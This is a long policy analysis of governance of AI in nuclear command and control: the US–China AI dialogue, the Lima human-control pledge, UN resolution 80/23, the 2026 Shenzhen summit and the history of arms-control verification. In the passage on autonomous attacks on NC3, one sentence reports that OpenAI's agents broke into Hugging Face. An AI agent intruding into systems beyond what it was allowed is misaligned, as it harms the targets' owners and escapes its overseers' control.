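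Neither announcement settled these questions, and the two governments were still setting up the channel in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which would be the least revealing kind of joint technical work. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column by Gilad Abiri, proposed going further by discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

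China's commerce ministry counted a conversation during the trade talks of 20–23 September as the first session of the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both announcements use the word "next", which fits this count better than some reports' description of the November talks as "inaugural" does. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed the 27th for the following session, but it is unconfirmed whether they met that day. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen the week before, at a leaders' meeting rather than a session of the dialogue.

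### When relations get worse

China suspended its arms control and non-proliferation talks with the United States on 17 July 2024 over weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023. Critics of relying on cooperation argue that a dispute that makes war more likely also gives one side a reason to stop talking, so cooperation is hardest to get when states most need it.

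Defenders reply that standing technical channels survive better than political talks because officers run them as routine work and both sides benefit, but the record only partly supports this.

| Year | Source of tension | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Shooting down of a Korean airliner, new American missiles in Europe | US–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles | Annual naval meetings, though the 1985 one was late |
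| 2014 | Russia's annexation of Crimea | Most US–Russian work on securing nuclear material | Missile launch notices |
| 2022 | American House speaker's visit to Taiwan | US–China meetings on maritime safety | Contact between leaders, who met three months later |
| 2023 | War in Ukraine | Russian notices under New START | Russian notices of ballistic missile launches |
| 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | US–China arms control talks | US–China meetings on maritime safety |

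The maritime meetings are the hardest case for the defenders to explain. China cancelled them even though they were routine, military and technical, and held under a 1998 agreement. They did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart. Many Chinese officials suspect that safety arrangements let American forces operate near China's coast at less risk. On that view, withholding cooperation is a way to make the United States more careful, and it is most useful in a crisis.

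Notices of missile launches have the best record. On 21 November 2024, at a dangerous stage of the war in Ukraine, Russia warned the United States through the risk reduction centre shortly before firing a new intermediate-range missile at Dnipro. China gave notice of its Pacific test two months after suspending the 2024 talks. A launch notice needs no visit or joint statement, and it protects the sender as well as the recipient. A meeting is easier to cancel in protest because doing so seldom causes the protesting government immediate harm.

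An AI incident channel could have the same advantage if it carried short notices between duty officers. A government whose AI agent had entered a rival's command network would want to explain itself at once, however bad relations were. It would have less reason to report a fault in its own warning software that no outsider had noticed, as the silence of 1983 suggests. Triolo also thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but only if it protected sensitive information well enough. Joint testing would probably be among the first things to stop in such periods.

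Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, set up the new dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. This may shield it from some quarrels over Taiwan, but it leaves the dialogue exposed to quarrels over tariffs. The trade truce behind the consultations was due to expire on 10 November 2026, and the two governments extended it by only two months. Trade officials also do not handle nuclear alarms. Work on military crisis communications is proceeding separately, and the leaders agreed in September to speed it up, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

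## Agreed limits on AI in nuclear decisions

An agreed limit restricts how far a government can automate its own nuclear forces, which hotlines and incident channels do not. In November 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed a sentence on human control, the only limit on nuclear AI that two rivals have both put in writing. The more that sentence rules out, the stronger the evidence that limits can come early.

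### What a limit can cover

A government that accepts a stated principle agrees to an aim, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear use, and decides for itself what that aim means for its systems. Governments can agree to a principle without revealing secrets, and it is short enough to include in a summit statement, but those that sign it can nearly always claim to be complying.

A list of forbidden functions is more exact. Two states might agree that no software may transmit a launch order unless an officer acts, that no machine-learning model may be the only source of an attack warning, and that no model may choose new nuclear targets during a war. An engineer with access to a system could tell whether it broke one of these rules. But a government that objects to an item hints at what it is building, and both sides may treat anything not listed as permitted.

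States could also promise not to attack each other's NC3 by autonomous means. This would cover a software agent that broke into a warning network nobody had chosen as a target. An intrusion ordered by a person would alarm the victim just as much, but autonomous attacks can happen without anyone intending them, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A government that wants to be able to disable an enemy's command system might also be more willing to give up autonomous attacks than all attacks. The main difficulty is that some satellites and networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so the parties would have to say which ones the ban protected, and each might prefer not to reveal that.

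A binding treaty is a legal form that could contain a principle, a list or a ban on attacks. It is harder to abandon than a summit statement but takes longer, since an American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify one. It is not necessarily more precise. The Stockholm Document of 1986, which was not a treaty, set a deadline in hours for states to admit inspectors.

### Human control and three machines

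A computer that launches missiles by itself is clearly not under "human control", but it is unclear whether the term covers a machine that leaves the last step to a person.

Suppose a president has six minutes to respond to an attack, and a language model has ranked four responses, from waiting to a large strike. The president picks one, so a human has decided. Human advisers also rank options, and American planners prepare the options long in advance. But an adviser can explain a recommendation and would usually give the same one an hour later, while the models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark often changed their answers when asked again.

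A government could measure how much control officers keep when a model ranks their options. In an exercise, half the officers would see the model's ranking, and half would see the same options in random order. If 30 per cent of officers chose a large strike when they saw no ranking, and 80 per cent chose it when the model ranked it first, the ranking would have changed the choice in about half the cases, even though a person made every choice. This would not prove that the ranking was wrong, because the officers may have had good reasons to follow it.

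A machine that filters what a leader sees is more dangerous, because the leader may not know that anything was left out. Suppose a satellite reports five missiles and a radar reports none. A model that summarises sensor data treats the radar reading as a fault and drops it. The president reads that five missiles are on their way and orders retaliation. A human made that decision, but might have made the opposite one after seeing the radar reading. Such a filter would remove the disagreement between sensors that gives officers a reason to check the raw data, as they did in 1979.

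A ban on filtering would be impractical, since nobody can read the output of every sensor and rule-based software has condensed it for decades. A workable rule would be narrower and might require that any reading that contradicts a warning reach the officer who validates the warning. This requirement would belong in a list of functions, since no one could derive it from the words "human control" alone.

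Perimetr, the Soviet retaliation system, is the hardest of the three cases. Its fixed rules operated only after someone in authority switched the system on, and officers in a bunker then had to launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. By their own later accounts, Soviet designers considered a version with no people in the bunker, but the military leadership rejected it.

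People arguably controlled Perimetr because they built it for this purpose, could leave it switched off, and kept an officer who could refuse. But that officer would have had no contact with any superior, only the machine's finding that a nuclear weapon had hit the country and years of training to act on it. A model that estimated from seismic and radiation data whether an explosion was nuclear could take over the sensing without changing the formal rules, and on paper the officer would have just as much control.

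Banning Perimetr might also have done harm. A Soviet leader who trusted the system had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning, because he could wait and retaliation would still follow if he was killed. Less automation is therefore not always safer, though it is uncertain whether Perimetr reassured anyone in this way.

### The principle from 2022 to 2024

Britain's defence ministry promised in June 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The working paper with France and the United States followed in July. In October, the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review repeated most of the paper's wording and applied it to presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Including termination is sensible because a command system that kept firing after a ceasefire would be as out of control as one that fired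 too early.

The three governments' promise covers actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. "Informing" is the most demanding word, and it surely covers filtering what the president sees. Congress wrote a policy on the subject into the annual defence law of December 2024, which mentioned the validation of orders and the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision, but not the information on which the president decides.

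In February 2023 the US State Department tried to extend the three-country promise to other countries. At a conference in The Hague it released a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which included the sentence on human control almost word for word. The final version of November 2023 left the sentence out because of resistance from countries without nuclear weapons, which, according to Su and colleagues, did not want to legitimise nuclear use by humans. The sentence would also have required nothing of those countries, since they had no nuclear forces to automate.

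More than 50 states eventually endorsed the declaration, but not China or Russia, the two governments whose promise Washington most wanted. Washington had dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons to gain the support of states that had no such weapons and so could not have broken it. That was a reasonable trade if the rules on conventional military AI mattered more. It left the nuclear question for direct talks, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments.

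Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point. *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (Reuters, in BusinessLIVE, 2024) called the agreement a first-of-its-kind step on two subjects where the countries had made little progress.

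Little cooperation had come before the agreement. The two governments' nuclear arms talks had stopped after one round, and BusinessLIVE reported that their first formal talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. Scholars and retired officials from the two countries had gone further in semi-official discussions of military AI since 2019, which probably gave each government some idea of what the other would accept.

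Transparency was one-sided. The United States had published its policy in 2022 and kept asking China to do the same, so Chinese officials had two years to consider the American text. China published no comparable nuclear pledge before Lima. As for awareness, both governments evidently thought it would be a bad idea to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they had not jointly studied which uses of AI were dangerous.

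The two governments agreed on a limit without most of the groundwork, which may have affected what they agreed. The Lima sentence covers the decision, and it forbids something that neither government is thought to want. It omits "informing and executing", the part of the 2022 wording that would cover the systems under development. It is unclear whether American negotiators proposed the longer wording and failed, or never tried.

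### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. The text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs:

1. The Assembly demands that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI.
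2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" this control and stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. They are also to inform relevant forums voluntarily, without prejudice to national security.
3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures to ensure that control.
4. It places the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

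The resolution calls for a limit, transparency, shared awareness and cooperation all at once. Its demand for human control applies immediately, and the common understandings are meant to support it. This is the purest example of the parallel approach, though a General Assembly resolution of this kind is not legally binding.

The drafters also dealt with the objection that had defeated the sentence in 2023. The first three paragraphs all apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", so a state could vote for human control without accepting that anyone should keep the weapons. That wording probably made it easier for opponents of nuclear weapons to support the text.

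The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. A companion resolution on military AI in general passed the same day by 167 to 5, and neither France nor the United Kingdom opposed it.

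Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarise the reasons some of these governments gave. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the text left out risks outside NC3 and did not account for differences in how nuclear states manage their systems and what they disclose about them.

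The Western complaint describes the text accurately. In the preamble, the Assembly welcomes AI for verifying disarmament but lists only dangers for command systems. Still, a government that expects AI to improve its early warning could accept human control of it, as all three had already done. They had a better objection available, that paragraph 1 covers the systems as a whole. Read literally, it could require human oversight of software that relays messages or re-routes traffic around a damaged satellite. The 2022 promise covered only "critical" actions, and the Lima sentence covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

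India's vote is harder to interpret. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), written by Indian authors, reports that in October 2025 India told the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that human judgment and oversight of military AI were essential. The article also finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon. India thus seems to agree with most of the text but declined to support it. China abstained, although the text approvingly quotes China's own statement with Biden.

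Awareness of the dangers does not explain every vote, as the American record shows. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed its successor in 2025. The American delegation said that the later text risked leading towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control of the technology. It gave this reason for its vote on the general resolution, not the nuclear one. American officials had not become less aware of the dangers in a year, but a new administration had taken office with a different view of international rules.

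The table applies the various wordings to the three machines. The entries are a plain reading of terms that governments have left undefined.

| Wording | Model that ranks options | Filter on what a leader sees | Perimetr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 working paper: actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Allowed if people can check the ranking | Forbidden if nobody can check what it removed | Doubtful, because sensors alone establish that an attack has happened |
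| Lima, 2024: the decision to use nuclear weapons | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, because officers launch the rockets |
| Resolution 80/23, paragraph 1: NC3 systems as a whole | Allowed if people oversee the model | Allowed if people oversee the filter | Doubtful, because nobody outside the bunker may be alive to oversee it |
| Resolution 80/23, paragraph 2: no autonomous start to a decision | Allowed | Doubtful if the filter also raises the alarm | Doubtful, because the system itself passes on launch authority |

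China and the United States have jointly affirmed only the wording that permits all three.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In autumn 2026, a new statement on nuclear AI seemed to be coming, this time with Russia. The *South China Morning Post* reported in November that Beijing, Moscow and Washington were negotiating the agenda for a three-way summit in Shenzhen. Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) relays a source's remark that the talks focused on areas of possible agreement, particularly the role of AI in nuclear command and control. Working groups had also discussed a joint statement against nuclear war.

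Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) adds that the negotiators had dropped North Korea's nuclear weapons and Ukraine from the list of topics. On this account, AI in nuclear command was on the agenda because it was easier than the alternatives. According to Sputnik, the report's sources also said that China saw progress on nuclear and strategic questions as a way to stabilise its relationship with the United States, which goes against the older Chinese position that political relations must improve before nuclear issues come up.

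There was reason for caution about the reports, which all came from one newspaper's unnamed sources. In November 2023 the same newspaper had reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge limits on AI in nuclear command. At their summit that month they agreed only to hold talks on AI, and the nuclear pledge came a year later. Fakti's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, a Bulgarian report from before the Shenzhen summit, described Russia as wary of formal restrictions that could reduce its military freedom of action, and noted that nobody had confirmed an agreement on any specific document.

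Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November and issued a four-point declaration that does not mention AI (full text in Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). In the fourth point, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. In the other points, they called for reform of the United Nations, planned to produce more refined petroleum, and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction.

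All three governments published the declaration. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that their versions differed mainly in the order in which they named the leaders and countries, so there is no doubt about what the three accepted. If the earlier reports were right, the statement against nuclear war survived the negotiations but the part on AI did not. It is unknown who removed the part on AI, or whether anyone had drafted it.

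The sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed it. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The promised dialogue is new for these three countries as a group, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it has no timetable. Putin told journalists that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

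It is unclear what the dialogue would cover. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's public remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. The omission could signal flexibility, but Trump told Fox News the same morning that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. If his account is accurate, China still holds to the condition in private. AI in NC3 would be a natural topic for countries that cannot agree on numbers. Russia said in 2025 that nuclear-weapon states had not discussed the subject among themselves before the General Assembly took it up, and the talks would also provide that discussion.

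The claim of an agreement on military AI comes from a separate meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on CNBC on 20 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later said both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

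These phrases differ in meaning. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule about "any military decisions" would forbid this, so Bessent probably meant the rule about major operations. That rule would cover nuclear strikes and other major operations, which would make the understanding wider than the Lima sentence. It is also weaker, since an officer who enters a code is "involved" in a launch without controlling the decision. Bessent did not connect the understanding to nuclear weapons. He spoke separately of a "very robust discussion" about containing their growth, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

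The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The remark does not mention military decisions, and it is Xi's proposal, not an agreement between the two men. The longer summary in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* includes the same remark, alongside passages on Taiwan and trade.

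That day, Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good. But in his speech to the wider summit, he said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. A bilateral understanding about military AI is compatible with that speech, but he would be unlikely to support a further General Assembly resolution.

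The Chinese account doesn't contradict Bessent, and the two leaders may well have said what he reported. But the Lima sentence appeared in both governments' summaries, while the Shenzhen understanding rests on one minister's interview. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Until Beijing confirms the content, the Shenzhen understanding is better counted as evidence that both leaders like the idea of human control than as a second agreed limit.

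### False assurance or a standard to build on

Critics fear that undefined pledges make people feel safer without changing any weapon or procedure. The arms control advocate Daryl Kimball welcomed the Shenzhen sentence on nuclear war but told The Korea Times, "We need much more than rhetoric."

A pledge gives false assurance only if someone believes it and then takes less care. Military planners in a rival state are unlikely to do so, since their job is to prepare for broken promises. Legislators and voters are more likely to. A member of parliament who asks how the armed forces use AI in nuclear command may be told that a human will always decide. That answer may be true but fail to mention the AI that filters the information the human sees.

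The American record since Lima partly supports this worry. Four months after the summit, General Cotton told senators about STRATCOM's plans to use AI in decision-making. Those plans complied with the Lima sentence, which does not restrict the tools used to prepare a decision. But there is no sign that the United States would have been more careful without the pledge, since STRATCOM wanted these tools for its own reasons.

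Defenders reply that a vague standard gives later negotiators a starting point. RSIS describes resolution 80/23 as a reference point for future talks, but admits that states have not agreed on how to define human control, what counts as oversight, or how to hold anyone accountable when so much is secret. The Assembly has already used the Lima sentence in this way, quoting it in the preamble to 80/23 and urging other states to make similar declarations.

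The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is a good precedent for turning a principle into law. In the autumn of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union each said that they did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The General Assembly welcomed these statements in October and called on all states to refrain from putting such weapons there. In January 1967 the two governments signed the Outer Space Treaty, which made the ban binding.

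The weakness of the Outer Space Treaty's wording showed at once. In November 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was testing a missile that would enter orbit but come down on its target before completing a full circle. He said that, for this reason, it did not break the treaty. The Soviet Union went on to deploy the missile. The two governments agreed to ban such missiles by name in the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty of 1979, which never entered into force. The early principle did lead to more exact rules, but they took twelve years to agree.

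Limits on AI in nuclear command are harder to agree on than the 1963 resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Both superpowers supported that resolution, but no nuclear-armed state voted for resolution 80/23. Several governments want AI in warning and planning, whereas neither superpower badly wanted bombs in permanent orbit. "Human control" also lacks the physical meaning that "in orbit" has, though even "in orbit" left room for dispute.

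Two years after Lima, nobody had built much on the pledge made there. The American and Chinese texts that set up the AI dialogue in September 2026 did not define it, and the three-way declaration in Shenzhen did not repeat it. Critics can fairly say that the pledge has not advanced. But moving from principle to treaty took over three years even for space, where it was easier, and no better agreement was on offer in November 2024. The charge that the pledge gives false assurance would be stronger if governments had chosen it over a detailed limit they could have had. The general statement issued in Shenzhen may be such a case, if the three countries really did have a text on nuclear AI within reach beforehand.

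The danger of false assurance depends heavily on whether governments say what they think their words cover. Washington and Beijing could each state publicly, for example, whether the Lima sentence requires that an officer be able to see readings that software has discarded, and whether it permits a system like Perimetr. Paragraph 2 of resolution 80/23 calls for something similar when it urges states to "operationalize" human control. When reporters asked Trump in September about sharing AI with China, he said he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but publishing an interpretation of the Lima sentence would not give away any technology.

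In this case, transparency would follow from the limit, because Chinese and American officials had no shared statement to interpret before November 2024. If their interpretations differed, both governments would learn that they had agreed on less than they thought, and it would be better to learn this before a crisis. A government could still publish a reassuring interpretation and ignore it.

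## Verification and the timing of limits

No outsider can check whether a government keeps its promise of human control. In May 2026, for example, the United States again promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. People who want limits to wait for verification argue that states will cheat on a limit nobody can check, and that cheating in NC3 would be especially dangerous. They add that satellites can count missile silos but cannot inspect software. States should therefore work out how to check a limit before they agree to it.

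According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), agreements on nuclear AI are unlikely because verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. By contrast, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for a formal, binding ban on AI in the launch process and separately recommends international validation protocols.

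### Control first or a ban first

Governments argued about this in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium, and would license and inspect the rest. The text of his speech, Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), states that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and penalties were in place. The plan would also have barred the great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to protect violators.

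Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Under his convention, states would ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, they would consider measures to ensure compliance only after carrying out the convention. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto.

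If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway, the authority might already have surveyed Soviet uranium deposits and taken charge of Soviet atomic plants while the United States still had its bombs. If Gromyko's plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, and nobody could have checked whether the Soviet Union was building any. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build them in August 1945. Each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first, which was the bomb for the United States and secrecy for the Soviet Union.

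The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it obscured the basic issue of inspection. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that bare prohibitions had failed before. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports his speech, in which he said that thirty countries had signed a 1925 protocol against gas and bacterial weapons, yet the major states had kept great stocks. But that protocol banned using the weapons, not owning them, and the European powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Each side would have noticed a gas attack at once and could have replied in kind, so the ban on using gas needed no inspectors.

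Soviet files suggest that Moscow's position on inspection was partly tactical. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, reports that a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned in October 1946 that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved adding international inspection bodies within the Security Council system to the Soviet proposal. The commission endorsed Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

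Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew President Harry Truman would not give up his. If so, changing the order of the steps would not have produced an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that both sides must be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one.

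### Satellites, germ weapons and the 1991 withdrawals

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles and bombers on both sides, with inspectors on the ground. The Soviet Union refused the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) found in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors in their weapons plants either.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT agreements. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited defences against them. Neither provided for inspections, and each side checked the other with its own satellites and electronic sensors. Both promised not to interfere with this monitoring, as did the parties to several later treaties, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial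 Superintelligence* (2025).

The negotiators limited silos and submarine launch tubes instead of missiles because satellites could photograph a silo but could not count missiles in storage. They also left the number of warheads on each missile unlimited, and both sides later fitted several. A limit that states can check may therefore miss much of the danger.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT after the freeze proposed in 1964 had failed. However, American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, and the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles in 1964 than in 1972. As Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, a freeze in 1964 would have made Soviet inferiority in missiles permanent. The narrower gap in 1972 may therefore explain SALT's success as much as better satellites do.

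The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature six weeks before the SALT agreements, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It requires no routine inspections. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly enlarged its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

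The Soviet violation is good evidence that some governments will cheat if nobody can check, but weaker evidence that the other parties would have been safer without the treaty. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for them. Without the treaty, the Soviet Union could have built the same weapons legally.

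Even exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme did not lead to inspections. Historians quoted by Coe and Vaynman say the United States opposed them in the 1990s, primarily to protect its own biodefence work. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, military AI is likely to be harder to verify than biological research, because software is intangible and changes fast.

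The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 also lacked verification, but they went much better. On 27 September, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. The two countries had spent nine years negotiating the START treaty on long-range weapons, which they signed in July 1991.

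These were parallel promises, with no treaty and no inspectors. By the middle of 1992, the United States had brought the weapons home from its ships and foreign bases, and the Soviet weapons from the other republics were back in Russia. Russia never let outsiders count what it destroyed, and American officials later accused it of breaking some of its promises. Even so, both countries gave up thousands of weapons much sooner than they could have if they had negotiated inspections first.

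The two unverified cases differ mainly in what the governments wanted. Soviet leaders wanted to have biological weapons, whereas in 1991 both presidents wanted tactical weapons removed from the collapsing Soviet Union. Each would also still have thousands of long-range weapons if the other cheated. The coup may also have helped. According to New Books Network, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty from domestic political change can enable arms control.

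### When monitoring reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman's model explains why some limits need monitoring and why states may refuse it. One state can arm in secret. Its rival watches and can respond by arming too or by attacking. Alternatively, the rival can offer better terms in their wider dispute for as long as it sees no sign of arming. Whether such a deal can last depends on six quantities:

- k, the cost of trying to arm for one period
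- λ, the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period
- τ, the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded
- G, how much better off the state would be if it armed successfully than if the rival caught and punished it
- S, what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war
- δ, the weight that states give to the next period compared with the present one

The rival can make compliance worthwhile if

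δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most the state can expect to lose by being found out. The state is found out if the rival detects its attempt or if the attempt succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone then sees the new weapons. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

In an invented example, S is 20, G is 100, k is 1, λ is 0.1, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Cheating is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and the expected loss is 2 + 18τ, so the rival needs at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If arming were twice as likely to succeed (λ = 0.2), the rival would need a 94 per cent chance. If success were worth 50 instead (G = 50), it would need an 11 per cent chance, and if success were worth 30, the deal would hold without monitoring.

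A rival needs no inspections if its satellites and spies already reveal enough to deter cheating, as with SALT. Otherwise, the state has to open itself to monitoring, which can also show the rival where the state is weak. If the rival learns enough, it does better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal, so there is a limit to how much openness is safe for the state. A deal with inspections is possible only if deterring cheating requires no more openness than that.

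Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as an example of a case where no level of inspection would have satisfied both sides. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes but kept obstructing inspectors. The agency that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would have exposed how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Nuclear command poses a similar problem, because an inspector looking for forbidden software would have to visit the sites that connect a country's leaders to their forces.

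The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how engineers can reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. A Soviet factory made the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked alike from outside. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors roaming its plants. American engineers instead designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured enough of a missile's second stage to tell the two types apart without revealing the details of the permitted one.

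### Whether secret automation pays

The model assumes that successful arming becomes public, because a state wants its rival to know about its new strength. This assumption matters for a state that might delegate its launch decision to a machine, because the main advantage of doing so, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), is the more believable nuclear threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested. An adversary will not fear a machine it does not know about, so to gain the bargaining advantage the state has to reveal the system and thereby admit breaking the limit.

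North Korea has publicly declared something similar so that its enemies would know about it. A law of September 2022 states that the country's forces will strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. This may mean that officers, rather than a computer, would launch without waiting for a new order.

Like Perimetr, a secret system could still ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. But a malfunction could start a war that destroyed its owner. The leader would also give up control over the country's most powerful weapons, which should worry a dictator who fears his own generals. Most governments would therefore gain little from secretly delegating the decision, and many would lose. The exception would be a government with a small arsenal that expected to lose its leaders in a first strike, though it would have good reason to publicise the system.

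Secretly using AI to inform the decision is much more tempting. If machine learning helps officers recognise a missile sooner, the state benefits whether or not anyone else knows. Installing it may require only a software update. A state could also break a limit by accident if a contractor replaced a rule-based component with a trained model and compliance officials did not notice. In the model's terms, success is likely and detection is hard, so a deal would require close monitoring.

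Cheating would be dangerous whether an agreement limits missiles or requires human control of launches. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that countries may do best to insist that their adversaries keep humans in control, since a fully autonomous rival would be worse for everyone. But that danger alone does not make an unverified pledge of human control a bad idea. Scrapping missiles leaves a country weaker if its rival secretly keeps some, but keeping its own officers in charge of launches does not leave it weaker if its rival removes theirs, which the rival could have done without any pledge. The pledge does harm if the honest government trusts it and stops monitoring its rival.

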